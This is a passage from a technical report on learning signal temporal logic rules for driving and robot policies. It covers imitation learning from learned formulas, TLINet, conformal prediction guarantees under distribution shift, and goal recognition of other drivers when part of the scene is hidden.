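(eventually(42–55) other < 2.94 and eventually(20–57) ego < 0.01 and always(24–46) ego < 5.55)

The formula has no units, but speed is probably in metres per second. The ego vehicle cannot control the other car's speed, so the clause about that speed works as a condition, and the rest of each branch is the required response.

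The upper branch applies when the other car drives on. If that car stays above 2.35 metres per second from step 45 to step 47, the ego vehicle must stay above 1.31 from step 20 to the end, which means it must not stop. The lower branch applies when the other car slows down. If that car drops below 2.94 at some point between steps 42 and 55, the ego vehicle must come to a standstill (below 0.01) at some point after step 20. Starting the window at step 20 excludes the beginning of the run, when both cars are stationary. Both branches contain the limit of 5.55 metres per second, or 20 kilometres per hour.

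In every recording, the other car meets exactly one of the two conditions, so the formula amounts to a pair of if-then rules. A driver couldn't follow them as instructions, because at step 30 nobody knows whether the other car will slow down at step 50. An ego vehicle that stops early out of caution breaks the rule if the other car then drives on. The rule is checked against a finished drive, so the policy has to learn which early signs to act on.

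Because the program trained the policy on this rule, the rule is a more credible explanation of the driving than one fitted afterwards to a finished network. But the rule is only a training goal, so the network may fail to satisfy it or may behave in ways that no clause covers. Liu and colleagues also ran the policy in CARLA, where cars move in a more complicated way than in the simple equations used in training. A built-in controller followed the policy's output, and the ego vehicle stopped for the pedestrian as intended. The evidence consists of sampled drives and snapshots, without a count of failures.

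### Adding a speed limit by hand

Some rules that an expert obeys may never show up in a learned formula, so Liu and colleagues let people add them. They wrote a speed limit as another STL formula and joined it to the learned rule with "and":

always(0–57) (ego ≤ 10 and ego > −1)

The lower bound is odd for a speed limit, but it probably keeps training for the widest margin from rewarding ever faster reversing. The margin of the clause "ego < 0.01" is 0.01 − v, where v is the car's speed, so a stationary car satisfies it by only 0.01 and a reversing car by more. The lower bound adds a second margin, v + 1, and the smaller of the two is largest when v is about −0.5. A policy that maximised the margin exactly would therefore still reverse briefly at about that speed, in metres per second.

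The researchers then imagined roadworks with a speed limit of 4. Both the other car and the expert's ego vehicle drive faster than that in the recordings, so the policy had no example of the slower driving to imitate. They changed the 10 in the formula to a 4 and retrained the policy network. The new policy kept to the lower limit and still satisfied the learned rule. A policy that only copies an expert would normally need new demonstrations for the same change.

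Training for the widest margin also affects this result. When the other car drives on well above its threshold, the ego vehicle's speed must stay above 1.31 metres per second and at or below 4. The margin is widest halfway between, at about 2.7, so the training favours driving well below the new limit. An engineer who edits a threshold therefore changes the policy's target speed as well as its speed limit.

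### Other cars that the recordings don't contain

The two conditions on the other car overlap. A car that holds a steady 2.6 metres per second is always above 2.35 and below 2.94, so it meets both. The rule then allows the ego vehicle to either stop or drive on.

Every car meets at least one of the two conditions. If a car isn't above 2.35 throughout steps 45 to 47, then at one of those steps it is at or below 2.35. That value is also below 2.94, and the step falls inside the other condition's window, so the car meets that condition. The faults are therefore cases where the rule accepts too much or requires the wrong thing. The examples below are invented, but the verdicts follow from the formula.

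| Other car | Meets the "drives on" condition | Meets the "slows down" condition | Ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 8 m/s | yes | no | must not stop |
| Stops at step 40 and stays there | no | yes | must stop |
| Holds 2.6 m/s | yes | yes | may do either |
| Holds 6 m/s to step 47, is stationary by step 52 | yes | yes | may do either |
| Stops at step 30, is back above 3 m/s by step 42 | yes | no | must not stop |

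The car that brakes late is more worrying than the slow car, because the rule still allows the ego vehicle to drive past it after it has stopped at the crosswalk, perhaps for a pedestrian. In the last row, the other driver has let someone cross and driven on, and an ego vehicle that waited alongside after step 20 would violate the rule.

The first row is a problem if the other driver ignores a pedestrian, because the rule then forbids the ego vehicle to stop, even if its own cameras detect the person.

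As with the earlier crosswalk rule, a car that stops to park triggers the same response as one that stops for a pedestrian. This is the safer kind of error, but it could leave the ego vehicle waiting beside a parked car, since no clause covers when to move off again. The rule also doesn't require the ego vehicle to stay stopped, so a brief halt at step 25 satisfies the clause regardless of what the vehicle does next.

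An engineer can remove the overlap by replacing the condition in the upper branch with the exact opposite of the one in the lower branch, "always(42–55) other ≥ 2.94". Every car then meets exactly one condition, and the slow car and the late braker both require a stop. In the 800 recordings, each car already met only one of the two original conditions, so the edited rule gives the same verdict for all of them. The data therefore provided no basis for selecting the safer version.

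The roadworks make the overlap more important. In that test, only the ego vehicle had to obey the limit of 4, while the other car kept its recorded speeds. On a real street, the limit would slow the neighbouring traffic too, and more cars would travel between 2.35 and 2.94 metres per second, so the learned half of the rule would need checking again even though the edit did not change it.

### The obstacle that vanished from the rule

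Liu and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot that moves around a flat area. The expert robot goes to region A or region B, then to region C, and always avoids an obstacle. The researchers recorded 300 such drives of 20 steps and converted them into distances from the centres of the three regions and the obstacle. They had no bad examples, so the first ones came from a policy with random weights. After four rounds, the program had learned this rule:

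(eventually(2–14) distance to A < 1.5 or eventually(4–12) distance to B < 0.86) and eventually(12–20) distance to C < 0.69

The rule describes the trip correctly but omits the obstacle. Liu and colleagues explain that the rule could classify the data without mentioning the obstacle, and that their method encourages simple formulas.

For example, suppose 40 of the random drives hit the obstacle, and all 40 also fail to reach C. The clause about C already rejects them. Adding "always, distance to the obstacle > 1" would make the formula longer without correcting any mistakes, so a method that favours short formulas leaves it out. The obstacle clause becomes useful only when some bad drive visits the right regions in the right order but hits the obstacle on the way.

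The policy could have supplied such a drive in a later round, but apparently it never did. The experts used both regions A and B, but the policy went to B from every starting point because switching between the regions brought no extra robustness. The final policy carried out the whole task, so its route must have kept clear of the obstacle, but the rule did not require this. If an engineer moved the obstacle onto that route, or used the formula to train another robot, nothing in the rule would make the new policy avoid the obstacle. Adding the missing clause by hand is easy, but someone would first have to notice the omission without any indication of it in the formula.

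The crosswalk rule probably lost the cars' positions in the same way. The data included those positions, and the dangerous behaviour after the first round was stopping in the wrong place. But a speed limit was enough to reject those drives, so the final rule doesn't specify where the ego vehicle should stop. The speed limit works as a substitute as long as the cars start where they did in the recordings.

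### What came after

A preference for short rules doesn't always remove a prohibition. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, also alternate between learning a rule and training a policy, and they penalise long formulas by the square of their excess size. Their rule learner evolves formulas without a template. In one task, a simulated agent has to reach a goal while always avoiding red regions, and avoiding blue ones until it has visited a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the program learned a rule that kept all of this, with distances close to the true ones:

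| | Distance to red, always | Distance to blue, until green | Distance at which green counts as reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | > 0.2 | > 0.25 | < 0.08 |
| Learned rule | > 0.205 | > 0.267 | < 0.081 |

The difference probably comes from how the policies are trained. Liu and colleagues train their policy on the formula alone, so it gains nothing by cutting through an obstacle. Cho and colleagues add a separate reward for getting close to the goal. If the rule omits the red regions, their policy can collect that reward sooner by driving through them, and those drives become the bad examples needed to learn the missing clause. For a city car, a reward for reaching the destination quickly might expose missing safety clauses in the same way, as long as the training stays in simulation.

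Because they knew the true rules, Cho and colleagues could also measure how much a learned rule leaves out. For each of four tasks, they took 1,000 runs that satisfied the learned rule and counted how many broke the true one. The share was zero when a roller had to keep pressing on a surface, 1.3 per cent in the red-and-blue task, 11.2 per cent for inserting a peg into a hole, and 18.5 per cent for visiting three regions in a fixed order. Their formulas express order with "until" and similar words instead of numbered time windows such as steps 42 to 55, which would make them better suited to a street. They tested the method on simulated tasks and a real robot arm, but not on a road.

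*DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses drone recordings of human drivers to learn a score for each change from one moment's position and speed to the next. The score is low if human drivers often make that change, and a planner keeps it below a limit. The reported rate of zero violations refers to this learned limit. Because the planner enforces the limit, the result is little evidence that the limit is right. People can edit the parts set by hand, such as a top speed of 13.9 metres per second and a minimum gap of 10 metres, but the learned part is a numerical function with no clauses to read or change.

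Two driving systems start from written rules instead. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses handwritten STL formulas, such as "this car is in front and too close", to reward a simulated motorway driver. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that proposes several actions for the same moment. Each action earns a score for obeying the traffic rules that apply and loses points for differing from what an expert did. The comparison with the expert can preserve good habits that nobody wrote down, much as the learned rule does for Liu and colleagues, but those habits stay inside the network, where nobody can read them.

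Another approach uses the rules as the policy, so the two cannot differ. In *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026), a neural network turns images into symbols, and learned probabilistic logical rules determine the actions. A missing clause would therefore affect the behaviour, and a test could reveal it. The method comes from research on learning games from images, and driving would also require rules about speeds, distances and time.

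## Rules learned by neural networks, and what a statistical guarantee covers

The imitation method of Liu and colleagues relies on a neural network that a program can translate into a formula. TLINet, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, is one such network, and it learns a rule through ordinary neural-network training. In this training, a program calculates how a tiny change to each number in the network would affect the errors, then moves every number slightly in the direction that reduces them. This works for a threshold, which can move from 14 metres to 13.9, but the choice between "always" and "eventually" has no intermediate values, and neither does the choice to include a clause or leave it out. TLINet therefore represents each of these choices by a number that varies smoothly during training and stands for a definite choice at the end.

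### How a network becomes a formula

The first layer compares the measurements with thresholds. At each time step, it computes a weighted sum of the measurements and subtracts a threshold, which gives the margin of one comparison. Training can adjust the weights and threshold directly.

Two trainable numbers, the start and the end, define a time window. The network turns them into a mask, a list with one weight per time step. The weight is 1 inside the window and 0 outside, with a short slope at each edge. If the slope is one step wide, a window from 4.3 to 8 gives step 4 a weight of 0.7 and steps 5 to 8 a weight of 1. Moving the start to 4.2 raises the weight of step 4 to 0.8, so the program can measure the effect of starting slightly earlier. The mask comes from TLINet's forerunner, described by Li, Cai and colleagues (2022) in *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for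 Interpretable Classification*. They wanted to avoid learning a separate weight for every step, which could produce several disconnected windows for one condition.

Robustness, the margin by which a recording satisfies a rule, causes another difficulty. "Eventually" takes the largest margin in the window, so a single step determines the result and training learns nothing from the others. A common remedy is softmax, a weighted average in which larger margins count for more. But this average can have the wrong sign. Li and colleagues give an example for "eventually(1–4) s > 1":

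| Step | Margin, s − 1 | Softmax weight | TLINet's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Robustness | 0.1 (exact) | −0.246 | 0.076 |

The recording satisfies the rule at step 1, yet softmax returns a negative number because the two large violations outweigh the small success. TLINet's version, called sparse softmax, first divides all the margins by the size of the largest one. The differences then become big enough for the low margins to lose almost all their weight. Li and colleagues prove that the sign is always right if a sharpness setting β is high enough. When the largest margin is rescaled to 1 and the recording has n steps, the condition is

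β e^β > (n − 1)/e

For 60 steps, a β of 2.3 is enough. The size of the robustness remains approximate, but the verdict matches the formula's.

To choose between "always" and "eventually", the network uses the fact that the smallest of several numbers is minus the largest of their negatives. One operation therefore serves for both words, with a switch κ:

κ × max(κ × margins)

The switch κ gives "eventually" when it is 1 and "always" when it is −1. Training adjusts the probability that κ is 1, and the program rounds that probability to set κ. Rounding would normally block the small adjustments, so the program calculates them as if it had not rounded.

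Each clause also has a probability of being in the formula. Suppose "or" joins two clauses with margins of 3 and 1, and their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. The result is 3 if the first clause is in the formula, and 1 if only the second is, so the average result is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 2.75. A penalty of p(1 − p) for each probability p pushes p towards 0 or 1, where the average equals the exact value. Another penalty grows with the number of clauses and keeps the formula short.

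After training, a program converts the network into a formula. It keeps the selected clauses, writes each switch as a word, and writes each mask as a time window. In one example, a five-layer network with nine modules reduces to "always(0–10) eventually(3–7) x < −0.7".

### Which of the tasks involve driving

TLINet's published tests use ship tracks, a simulated robot and artificial waves, but no road traffic. On the ship tracks, the three versions of TLINet took between 27 and 129 seconds to train, compared with 1,996 seconds for the boosted decision trees of Aasi and colleagues. An ordinary recurrent network took 19 seconds and also made no errors, but it produces no formula. The comparison lists a 1 per cent error rate for the boosted trees, although Aasi and colleagues had reached zero with three trees, so TLINet's advantage over them is clearer in speed than in accuracy.

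The robot test helps to explain the obstacle that vanished from the rule of Liu and colleagues. TLINet learned from 1,000 successful runs and 1,000 failures, and some of the failed robots reached the target but hit an obstacle on the way. This time the rule kept the obstacle:

eventually(46–49) (7.98 < x < 11.01 and 8.00 < y < 10.55) and always(1–49) (x < 3.01 or x > 6.00 or y < 3.14 or y > 4.97)

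The "always" clause requires the robot to stay out of a rectangle. Without it, the formula would have accepted the collisions, so including it was worth making the formula longer.

The 2022 forerunner did have a driving test, with simulated tracks of six manoeuvres: going straight, stopping at a stop sign and going on, turning left into either of two lanes, changing lanes, and overtaking. There were 2,000 tracks of 40 steps for each manoeuvre, and the network learned to tell them apart in pairs. For going straight as opposed to overtaking, it learned

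always(0–39) x > −1.97

where lane 1 runs from −2 to 2 and lane 2 from −6 to −2. Li and colleagues read this as "the vehicle always stays in lane 1". The formula has no upper limit, though, so a car that leaves lane 1 on the other side, at x = 3, also satisfies it. Overtaking cars in the data only ever moved towards lane 2, so a second limit would not have corrected any errors. The tracks also contain a single vehicle each, which means that no rule learned from them can describe a reaction to a pedestrian or another car.

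In the later *Guided by Stars*, Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025) choose the formulas before training instead of learning them. They generate a library of short STL formulas, dropping any that behave much like one already chosen, and their network classifies a recording by how closely it matches each formula. The network can explain a single classification with the few formulas that mattered most for it, whereas TLINet gives every member of a class the same explanation. It can also combine these individual explanations into a description of a whole class.

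### Conformal prediction from the beginning

A learned formula gives a verdict on each new recording but no measure of doubt. Conformal prediction adds one by returning a set of labels that contains the true label with a probability chosen in advance, called the coverage. For the crosswalk, the set might contain "pedestrian", "no pedestrian", both or neither. Both labels together mean that the method cannot decide, and an empty set means that the recording fits neither label well. The procedure has four steps:

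1. Set aside n labelled recordings that played no part in training, the calibration set.
2. Give each one a score for how badly it fits its true label.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the cut-off, where k is (n + 1) × coverage, rounded up.
4. For a new recording, calculate the score of every possible label and keep the labels that score no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 calibration recordings and 95 per cent coverage, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. The new recording's score for its true label brings the total to 100 scores. If the new recording is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set includes the true label.

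A poor rule gets the same coverage as a good one, but its prediction sets are larger. The guarantee does require the recordings to be exchangeable, which means that putting them in a different order would not change how probable they are together. Nothing may distinguish the new recording in advance from those in the calibration set.

The 95 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets that someone might have collected. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this average from a guarantee for the calibration set actually in use. With 99 recordings, by the standard formula for such rankings, about one calibration set in twenty gives a true coverage below 91 per cent. An engineer who wants to be 95 per cent confident that the set in use gives at least 95 per cent coverage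 has to use the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th, which makes the prediction sets larger.

### A score based on a rule's margin

Most classifiers output a probability for each label, which converts easily into a score. An STL rule instead outputs a robustness value, and recordings have no "correct" robustness to compare it with. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, solved this problem with a score that has only three levels.

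They split the calibration set in two and use one part to measure the margin m, the smallest distance from zero among the correctly classified recordings. (Their formula, taken literally, gives m = 0 if that part contains a single error, but their description counts only the correct ones.) The other part supplies the scores. A label scores 0 if the robustness is on its side of zero by at least m, 1 if the robustness is closer to zero than m, and a large number M if it is on the wrong side by more than m. The possible cut-offs are then 0, 1 and M, and the sets follow from the definitions:

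| Robustness | Score of "good" | Score of "bad" | Set if cut-off is 0 | Set if cut-off is 1 | Set if cut-off is M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above m | 0 | M | good | good | both |
| between −m and m | 1 | 1 | neither | both | both |
| below −m | M | 0 | bad | bad | both |

Li and colleagues prove that the score does not depend on the units of measurement, because multiplying every robustness by a number multiplies m by the same number. The proof covers a rule that involves only speeds, but not the crosswalk rule, where converting only the speeds can change which of the two margins counts.

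Conformal prediction usually comes after training and has no influence on the rule. Li and colleagues built it into the training of TLINet and called the result TLICP. They use an equivalent form of the procedure, based on p-values. The p-value of a label is

(number of calibration scores at least as high as the label's own + 1) / (n + 1)

and a label enters the set if its p-value exceeds 1 minus the coverage. With 99 calibration recordings and 95 per cent coverage, a label with four such scores has a p-value of 0.05 and stays out, while one with five has 0.06 and gets in.

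Each comparison in the count gives a yes or no, so during training the program replaces it with a smooth curve between 0 and 1. The program splits every batch of training recordings into a mock calibration half and a mock test half, then adjusts the formula to raise the p-value of the true label and lower that of the false one. After training, it discards the smooth version and runs the exact procedure on the real calibration set, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how good the approximation was.

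The tests used a simulated robot arm and did not involve driving. In the easier task, the arm puts a block into a basket without touching a barrier, and in the harder one it must place block A and then block B. Each task had 2,000 recordings, split into 60 per cent for training, 20 for calibration and 20 for testing. The comparison method, ConfTr, penalises large prediction sets during training and must be retrained for each coverage level.

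| Misclassification rate | TLINet alone | TLICP | ConfTr, best of five levels | ConfTr, worst of five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 1.25% | 0.50% | 0.75% | 4.75% |
| Two blocks in order | 5.38% | 2.18% | 2.35% | 4.16% |

For one block, the gain over TLINet alone is three recordings in 400. The gain in the harder task is more convincing, at about 13 in 400.

TLICP and the best ConfTr models both produced sets that contained one label on average at coverage levels up to 99.5 per cent for one block and 99 per cent for two. In the one-block task, the tie may reflect the amount of data more than the quality of the rules. If Li and colleagues divided the 400 calibration recordings equally, they had 200 scores for setting the cut-off. The cut-off for 99.5 per cent coverage is then the largest score. For 99.6 per cent or more, 200 scores are too few to set a cut-off, so every set has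 to contain both labels.

The rule for the harder task is

always(24–38) (112.10 < x₁ < 146.98 and 63.74 < y₁ < 88.83)

where x₁ and y₁ give the position of block A. Block B does not appear. Li and colleagues explain that block A's behaviour was sufficient to classify the recordings, and they regard the shorter rule as an advantage. For sorting recordings it is one. As a description of the task it fails in the same way as the rule without the obstacle, since a robot that places block A correctly and throws block B on the floor would satisfy it. The coverage guarantee holds regardless.

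### Correct labels from false rules

With more than two classes, the classifier of Wang and colleagues can pick the right class for a recording that violates that class's rule. In their experiments, each class has one formula, which its own recordings should satisfy and all others should violate. Suppose a recording of class 1 has robustness −0.1, −0.5 and −0.8 for the formulas of classes 1, 2 and 3. The negative values mean that it violates all three. The classifier still picks class 1, because the recording misses that formula by only 0.1, compared with 0.5 and 0.8 for the others.

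Accuracy does not measure this, so Wang and colleagues added two measures. The positive satisfaction rate is the share of required formulas that hold, which here means the share of recordings that satisfy their own class's rule. The codeword satisfaction rate is stricter, counting only recordings that also violate every other class's rule. The tests again used data from outside driving: 2,000 ship tracks in three classes, 17,500 artificial tracks in seven classes, and 3,620 recordings of a simulated robot arm doing twelve tasks.

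| Data | Stage | Correct label | Own rule holds | Own rule holds and no other does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | first | 98.0% | 92.4% | 87.2% |
| Ships | tightened | 96.0% | 87.3% | 79.7% |
| Artificial tracks | first | 99.6% | 96.6% | 72.2% |
| Artificial tracks | tightened | 99.5% | 94.4% | 69.5% |
| Robot arm | first | 90.1% | 71.7% | 57.9% |
| Robot arm | tightened | 89.5% | 70.8% | 56.8% |

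For the robot arm, the program labels nine recordings in ten correctly, but nearly three in ten violate the rule that is supposed to describe them. The worst case is rotating a block. Its rule includes a height limit slightly outside the range of the recordings, so none of the test recordings satisfy the rule, although the program still labels 71 per cent of them correctly. The rule would therefore be a false explanation of why the program labelled any of these recordings "rotate".

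The "tightened" rows show a second stage of training, which tightens loose thresholds, as TeLEx does. It changes only the thresholds, keeping each formula's form and windows, and aims for a robustness of about 0.15 with each measurement scaled from 0 to 1. For gaps that range up to 50 metres, this would leave 7.5 metres of slack. On the ship tracks, the upper quartile of robustness fell from 0.31 to 0.16 among rules that held both before and after tightening.

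All recordings share the same threshold, so a change that removes slack for most of them pushes some borderline ones into violation. Wang and colleagues add a penalty for such violations. When they quadrupled its weight, the share of ships satisfying their own rule rose from 75.7 to 87.3 per cent, while accuracy fell from 97.6 to 96.0 per cent. Choosing the more accurate version would therefore have meant choosing the one whose rules were false more often. On the other two data sets, the selection procedure kept a version from the start of the second stage, so those rows hardly differ.

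The first stage also rewards wide margins between recordings that satisfy a rule and those that violate it, which made the results worse for the ships. Removing this reward raised accuracy to 100 per cent and the share of recordings satisfying their own class's rule to 98.4 per cent. On the artificial tracks, removing it raised that share to 99.8 per cent, but the strict measure dropped from 72.2 to 56.5 per cent because more recordings also satisfied other classes' rules.

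### A separate cut-off for each class

Like a low misclassification rate, a high overall coverage can conceal a rare class that the method nearly always misses. Wang and colleagues therefore calibrate each class separately, using only the calibration recordings of that class to find its cut-off. They aimed for 90 per cent coverage:

| Data | Worst class, one cut-off for all | Worst class, separate cut-offs |
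|---|---|---|
| Ships | 79.4% | about 92% |
| Artificial tracks | 46.0% | 87.2% |
| Robot arm | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Two of the corrected figures are still below 90 per cent. This is consistent with the guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets. The robot data had 456 calibration recordings for twelve tasks, or 38 per task, so both the cut-offs and the measured coverage vary a good deal by chance. Separate cut-offs also raised the average set size for the robot arm from 1.13 to 1.25 labels.

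A rare class may have too few examples for the guarantee to be useful. With 99 examples of the class, 99 per cent coverage uses the largest score as the cut-off, so a single odd or mislabelled recording determines it. With 98 examples, k is 99 × 0.99 = 98.01, rounded up to 99, but there is no 99th score, so the method has to include the class in every set. This satisfies the guarantee but gives the car no information about whether the class applies. If a child steps out from behind a parked van in 1 recording out of 1,000, collecting 99 examples takes about 99,000 recordings.

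### The label is covered, but the rule is not

Wang and colleagues state that their guarantee covers whether the true label is in the prediction set, not whether the formula holds. For example, calibration can give the "rotate" label 90 per cent coverage even though its rule is false for every test recording. A class's cut-off must be zero for its label's inclusion in a set to mean that the recording meets all of the class's requirements, at least with equality. The cut-off is zero when enough of the calibration recordings also meet those requirements.

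The guarantee also provides no evidence about causes. The two crosswalk rules described earlier, one based on the gap and one on the difference in height, could each be calibrated to 95 per cent coverage on the same hill. Both sets of predictions would be valid there, but the coverage would not show that the height rule loses half its meaning on a flat road.

A statistical guarantee can cover the formulas themselves. Chen, Giustini and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning*, run a rule learner such as TLINet several times and keep formulas that are short and sufficiently different from each other. They set the limits on length and similarity, and the stopping point, so that the collection very probably contains at least one formula that reaches a chosen accuracy. The guarantee doesn't identify which formula that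 is, and accuracy still means sorting recordings correctly. Their data come from mobile networks rather than driving.

The drawback is that calibration now needs whole tasks instead of single recordings. For streets, a task might be one crosswalk with its own training and validation recordings. Suppose we require 95 per cent confidence that the collection fails on at most 10 per cent of tasks. Even if it never failed during calibration, testing a single choice of limits would take 29 tasks, because 29 is the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is below 0.05.

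### When the traffic changes

Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption when someone shuffles a set of recordings and splits it in two, as in the experiments above. A car on the road encounters new streets, seasons and drivers that differ systematically from the calibration set. Long and colleagues note that calibration data may also be out of date or come from different sensing conditions. The true coverage can then be above or below its target.

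*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test on nuScenes, a collection of real city driving data. The test used predictions of where vehicles will go rather than STL rules, but the calibration works the same way. After calibration on vehicles slower than 5 metres per second, coverage was 89.7 per cent for similar vehicles and 99.8 per cent for faster ones, whose paths are straighter and easier to predict. The paper concludes that coverage never falls short when speeds differ between calibration and testing, but it tested only the change from slow to fast. Calibrating on fast vehicles and testing on slow ones would probably produce cut-offs that are too low.

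One remedy is to give more weight to calibration recordings that resemble the new conditions. If 10 per cent of the calibration recordings show wet roads but half of the new driving is on wet roads, each wet recording should count 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each dry one 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* applies this method to TLINet's rules. It estimates the weights from how densely the old and new recordings cluster around each example, and limits extreme values, so the weights are only approximations. It also requires the calibration recordings to include every kind of situation found in the new conditions, because weighting cannot make up for missing situations.

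Weighting also assumes that a given recording would have the same label in both places. The paper calls this natural because it defines labels by an STL formula, which depends only on the recording. At the crosswalk, however, the label is whether a pedestrian is there, which depends on local habits. In a city where drivers often stop in the traffic lane to unload, the same braking by the car ahead would more often mean a delivery. If the recordings looked identical in both cities, all the weights would be 1 and the coverage would still be wrong.

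Newly labelled data from the new place avoids that assumption. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes* also tests a predictor of pedestrians' paths that was trained on four locations and applied to a fifth. The researchers calibrated on half of the fifth location's recordings and tested on the other half, and coverage averaged 90.9 per cent over the five possible choices of the new location. The predictor didn't need retraining, but the calibration set had to come from the place where it was used. A rule about hidden pedestrians at 99 per cent coverage therefore needs at least 99 labelled recordings of pedestrians from each new city, and more whenever the city's traffic changes.

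## Guessing another driver's goal when part of the scene is hidden

In the crosswalk simulations, the other car had only one reason to stop. On a real street, a driver who slows down near a crosswalk may also be about to turn, so interpreting the slowdown depends on knowing where the driver is going. Researchers use the term "goal recognition" for inferring this destination from the car's movement. The goal is usually an exit from a junction or roundabout.

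Knowing a vehicle's intended exit makes roundabout forecasts more accurate. *ROSA* (2026) describes a model that predicts which entries to a roundabout will be occupied. When forecasting five seconds ahead, the model identified 47 per cent of the occupied entries, and 56 per cent of its "occupied" forecasts were right. Both figures rose to 75 per cent when each vehicle's intended exit was added as an input.

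Exits are also easier to label than most intentions, because a recording shows where the car went. In *GRIT*, Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021) labelled each car with the first exit it came close to (within 1.5 metres at one junction) and discarded cars that reached none.

### A stop with two explanations

*Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hanna, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that has stopped and left a gap in front of it. The driver may be letting the ego vehicle in, or may be waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming car that a building hides from the ego vehicle. In the second case, pulling into the gap would be dangerous.

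Their method, GOFI, infers the goal and the hidden road user together. For each combination of the two, a planner finds the cheapest drive under a fixed cost function. The program then compares this with the actual drive, completed by the best continuation:

likelihood = exp(β × (cost of the best drive − cost of the actual drive))

The parameter β sets how strongly inefficient driving counts against an explanation. The example below uses invented costs, β = 1 and the researchers' 10 per cent prior probability that there is a hidden car.

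| Goal | Hidden car? | Prior | Extra cost of stopping | Likelihood | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | yes | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 74% |
| Turn | no | 0.45 | 4 | 0.018 | 12% |
| Straight on | yes | 0.05 | 4 | 0.018 | 1% |
| Straight on | no | 0.45 | 4 | 0.018 | 12% |

The stop raises the probability of a hidden car from 10 to about 76 per cent, and the probability of a turn from 50 to 86 per cent. A program that ignored hidden cars would still assign the two goals equal probability, because stopping would be equally wasteful for both.

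Hanna and colleagues tested GOFI in four simulated scenes, including one with a pedestrian hidden behind a car that slows down. For three of the scenes, they also ran a version in which the ego vehicle could eventually see the hidden road user. In those versions, planning with GOFI's full range of explanations avoided every collision, while planning with only the most likely explanation still led to collisions in one scene because it left out unlikely but dangerous possibilities.

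The drawback is the amount of planning. Five places that may each hide a vehicle give 32 combinations, and with three goals the program needs 2 × 3 × 32 = 192 plans for every visible car. Someone also has to list the hiding places in advance.

### Decision trees instead of plans

GRIT avoids planning by learning decision trees from recorded traffic. It needs a separate tree for each exit and type of manoeuvre at a particular site, and it assumes that the ego vehicle can see every nearby car. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) presents OGRIT, a method from a University of Edinburgh group that removes both restrictions.

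OGRIT finds a car's candidate goals by following the lane connections on a detailed map from the car's current lane to the nearest exits or the visible end of a lane. The map covers streets that the ego vehicle can't see, so a hidden exit can still be a candidate. Each candidate has a type, such as "straight on", "exit roundabout" or "enter right", which means turning right onto a road with priority. OGRIT has one decision tree per type, so a tree learned at one junction also works at others.

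For each candidate goal, the program calculates features a person can understand, including the car's speed, its angle in its lane, the length of its path to the exit, whether it is in the correct lane, and the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead and of any oncoming vehicle. On a roundabout, the program also counts exits from where the car entered. Each question in the tree checks one feature at the current moment, unlike the questions in the crosswalk trees, which were STL formulas about a time window.

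As with the crosswalk trees, at each fork the program picks the feature and threshold that best separate the samples. It measures the separation by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when half the samples come from cars that took the exit in question and zero when all or none do. A tree can be at most seven questions deep, and every leaf must contain at least 10 training samples.

### Branching on what is missing

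OGRIT finds hidden areas on a flat map of the scene. It draws lines from the centre of the ego vehicle past the edges of each building and vehicle, and treats the area behind each one as hidden, along with everything more than 100 metres away. If an oncoming car could be in a hidden area, OGRIT treats the car's speed as missing. It records "no oncoming car" only when the view is clear. The exit number is also missing if the ego vehicle didn't see where the car entered the roundabout.

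If a feature can be missing, a decision tree can use it only after checking that it is present. This creates a problem in training, because the check may be useless by itself. Suppose 100 cars stopped at a fork. The oncoming lane was hidden for 40 of them and visible for 60, and half of each group took the exit. Checking whether the lane was hidden doesn't reduce the uncertainty about which cars took the exit. But among the 60 visible cases, the presence of an oncoming car might perfectly separate the cars that took the exit from those that didn't.

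Scoring one question at a time would never reveal this, so OGRIT scores a question together with the next one and applies a penalty for the extra complexity.

### From leaf values to probabilities

Cars that took a particular exit are usually a minority of the samples, so the program weights them to count as much in total as the others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 samples come from cars that took the exit. Each of these then counts nine times as much as each of the rest. If a leaf has 30 samples from cars that took the exit and 90 from cars that didn't, its value is

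(9 × 30) / (9 × 30 + 90) = 0.75

The program also adds a small constant to the counts, which this example leaves out. To get probabilities, it divides each candidate's value by the sum for all candidates. Values of 0.75, 0.30 and 0.15 for three exits become 62.5, 25 and 12.5 per cent. OGRIT treats all exits as equally likely beforehand, whereas GRIT also uses how often drivers chose each exit in the training data.

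Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues call the leaf values likelihoods, but strictly a likelihood is the probability of the observations given the exit. A leaf value is the share of cars with those observations that took the exit, after reweighting. Drivers therefore may not take an exit 62.5 per cent of the time when the program gives it that probability, and the experiments didn't test whether they do.

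### One path through a published tree

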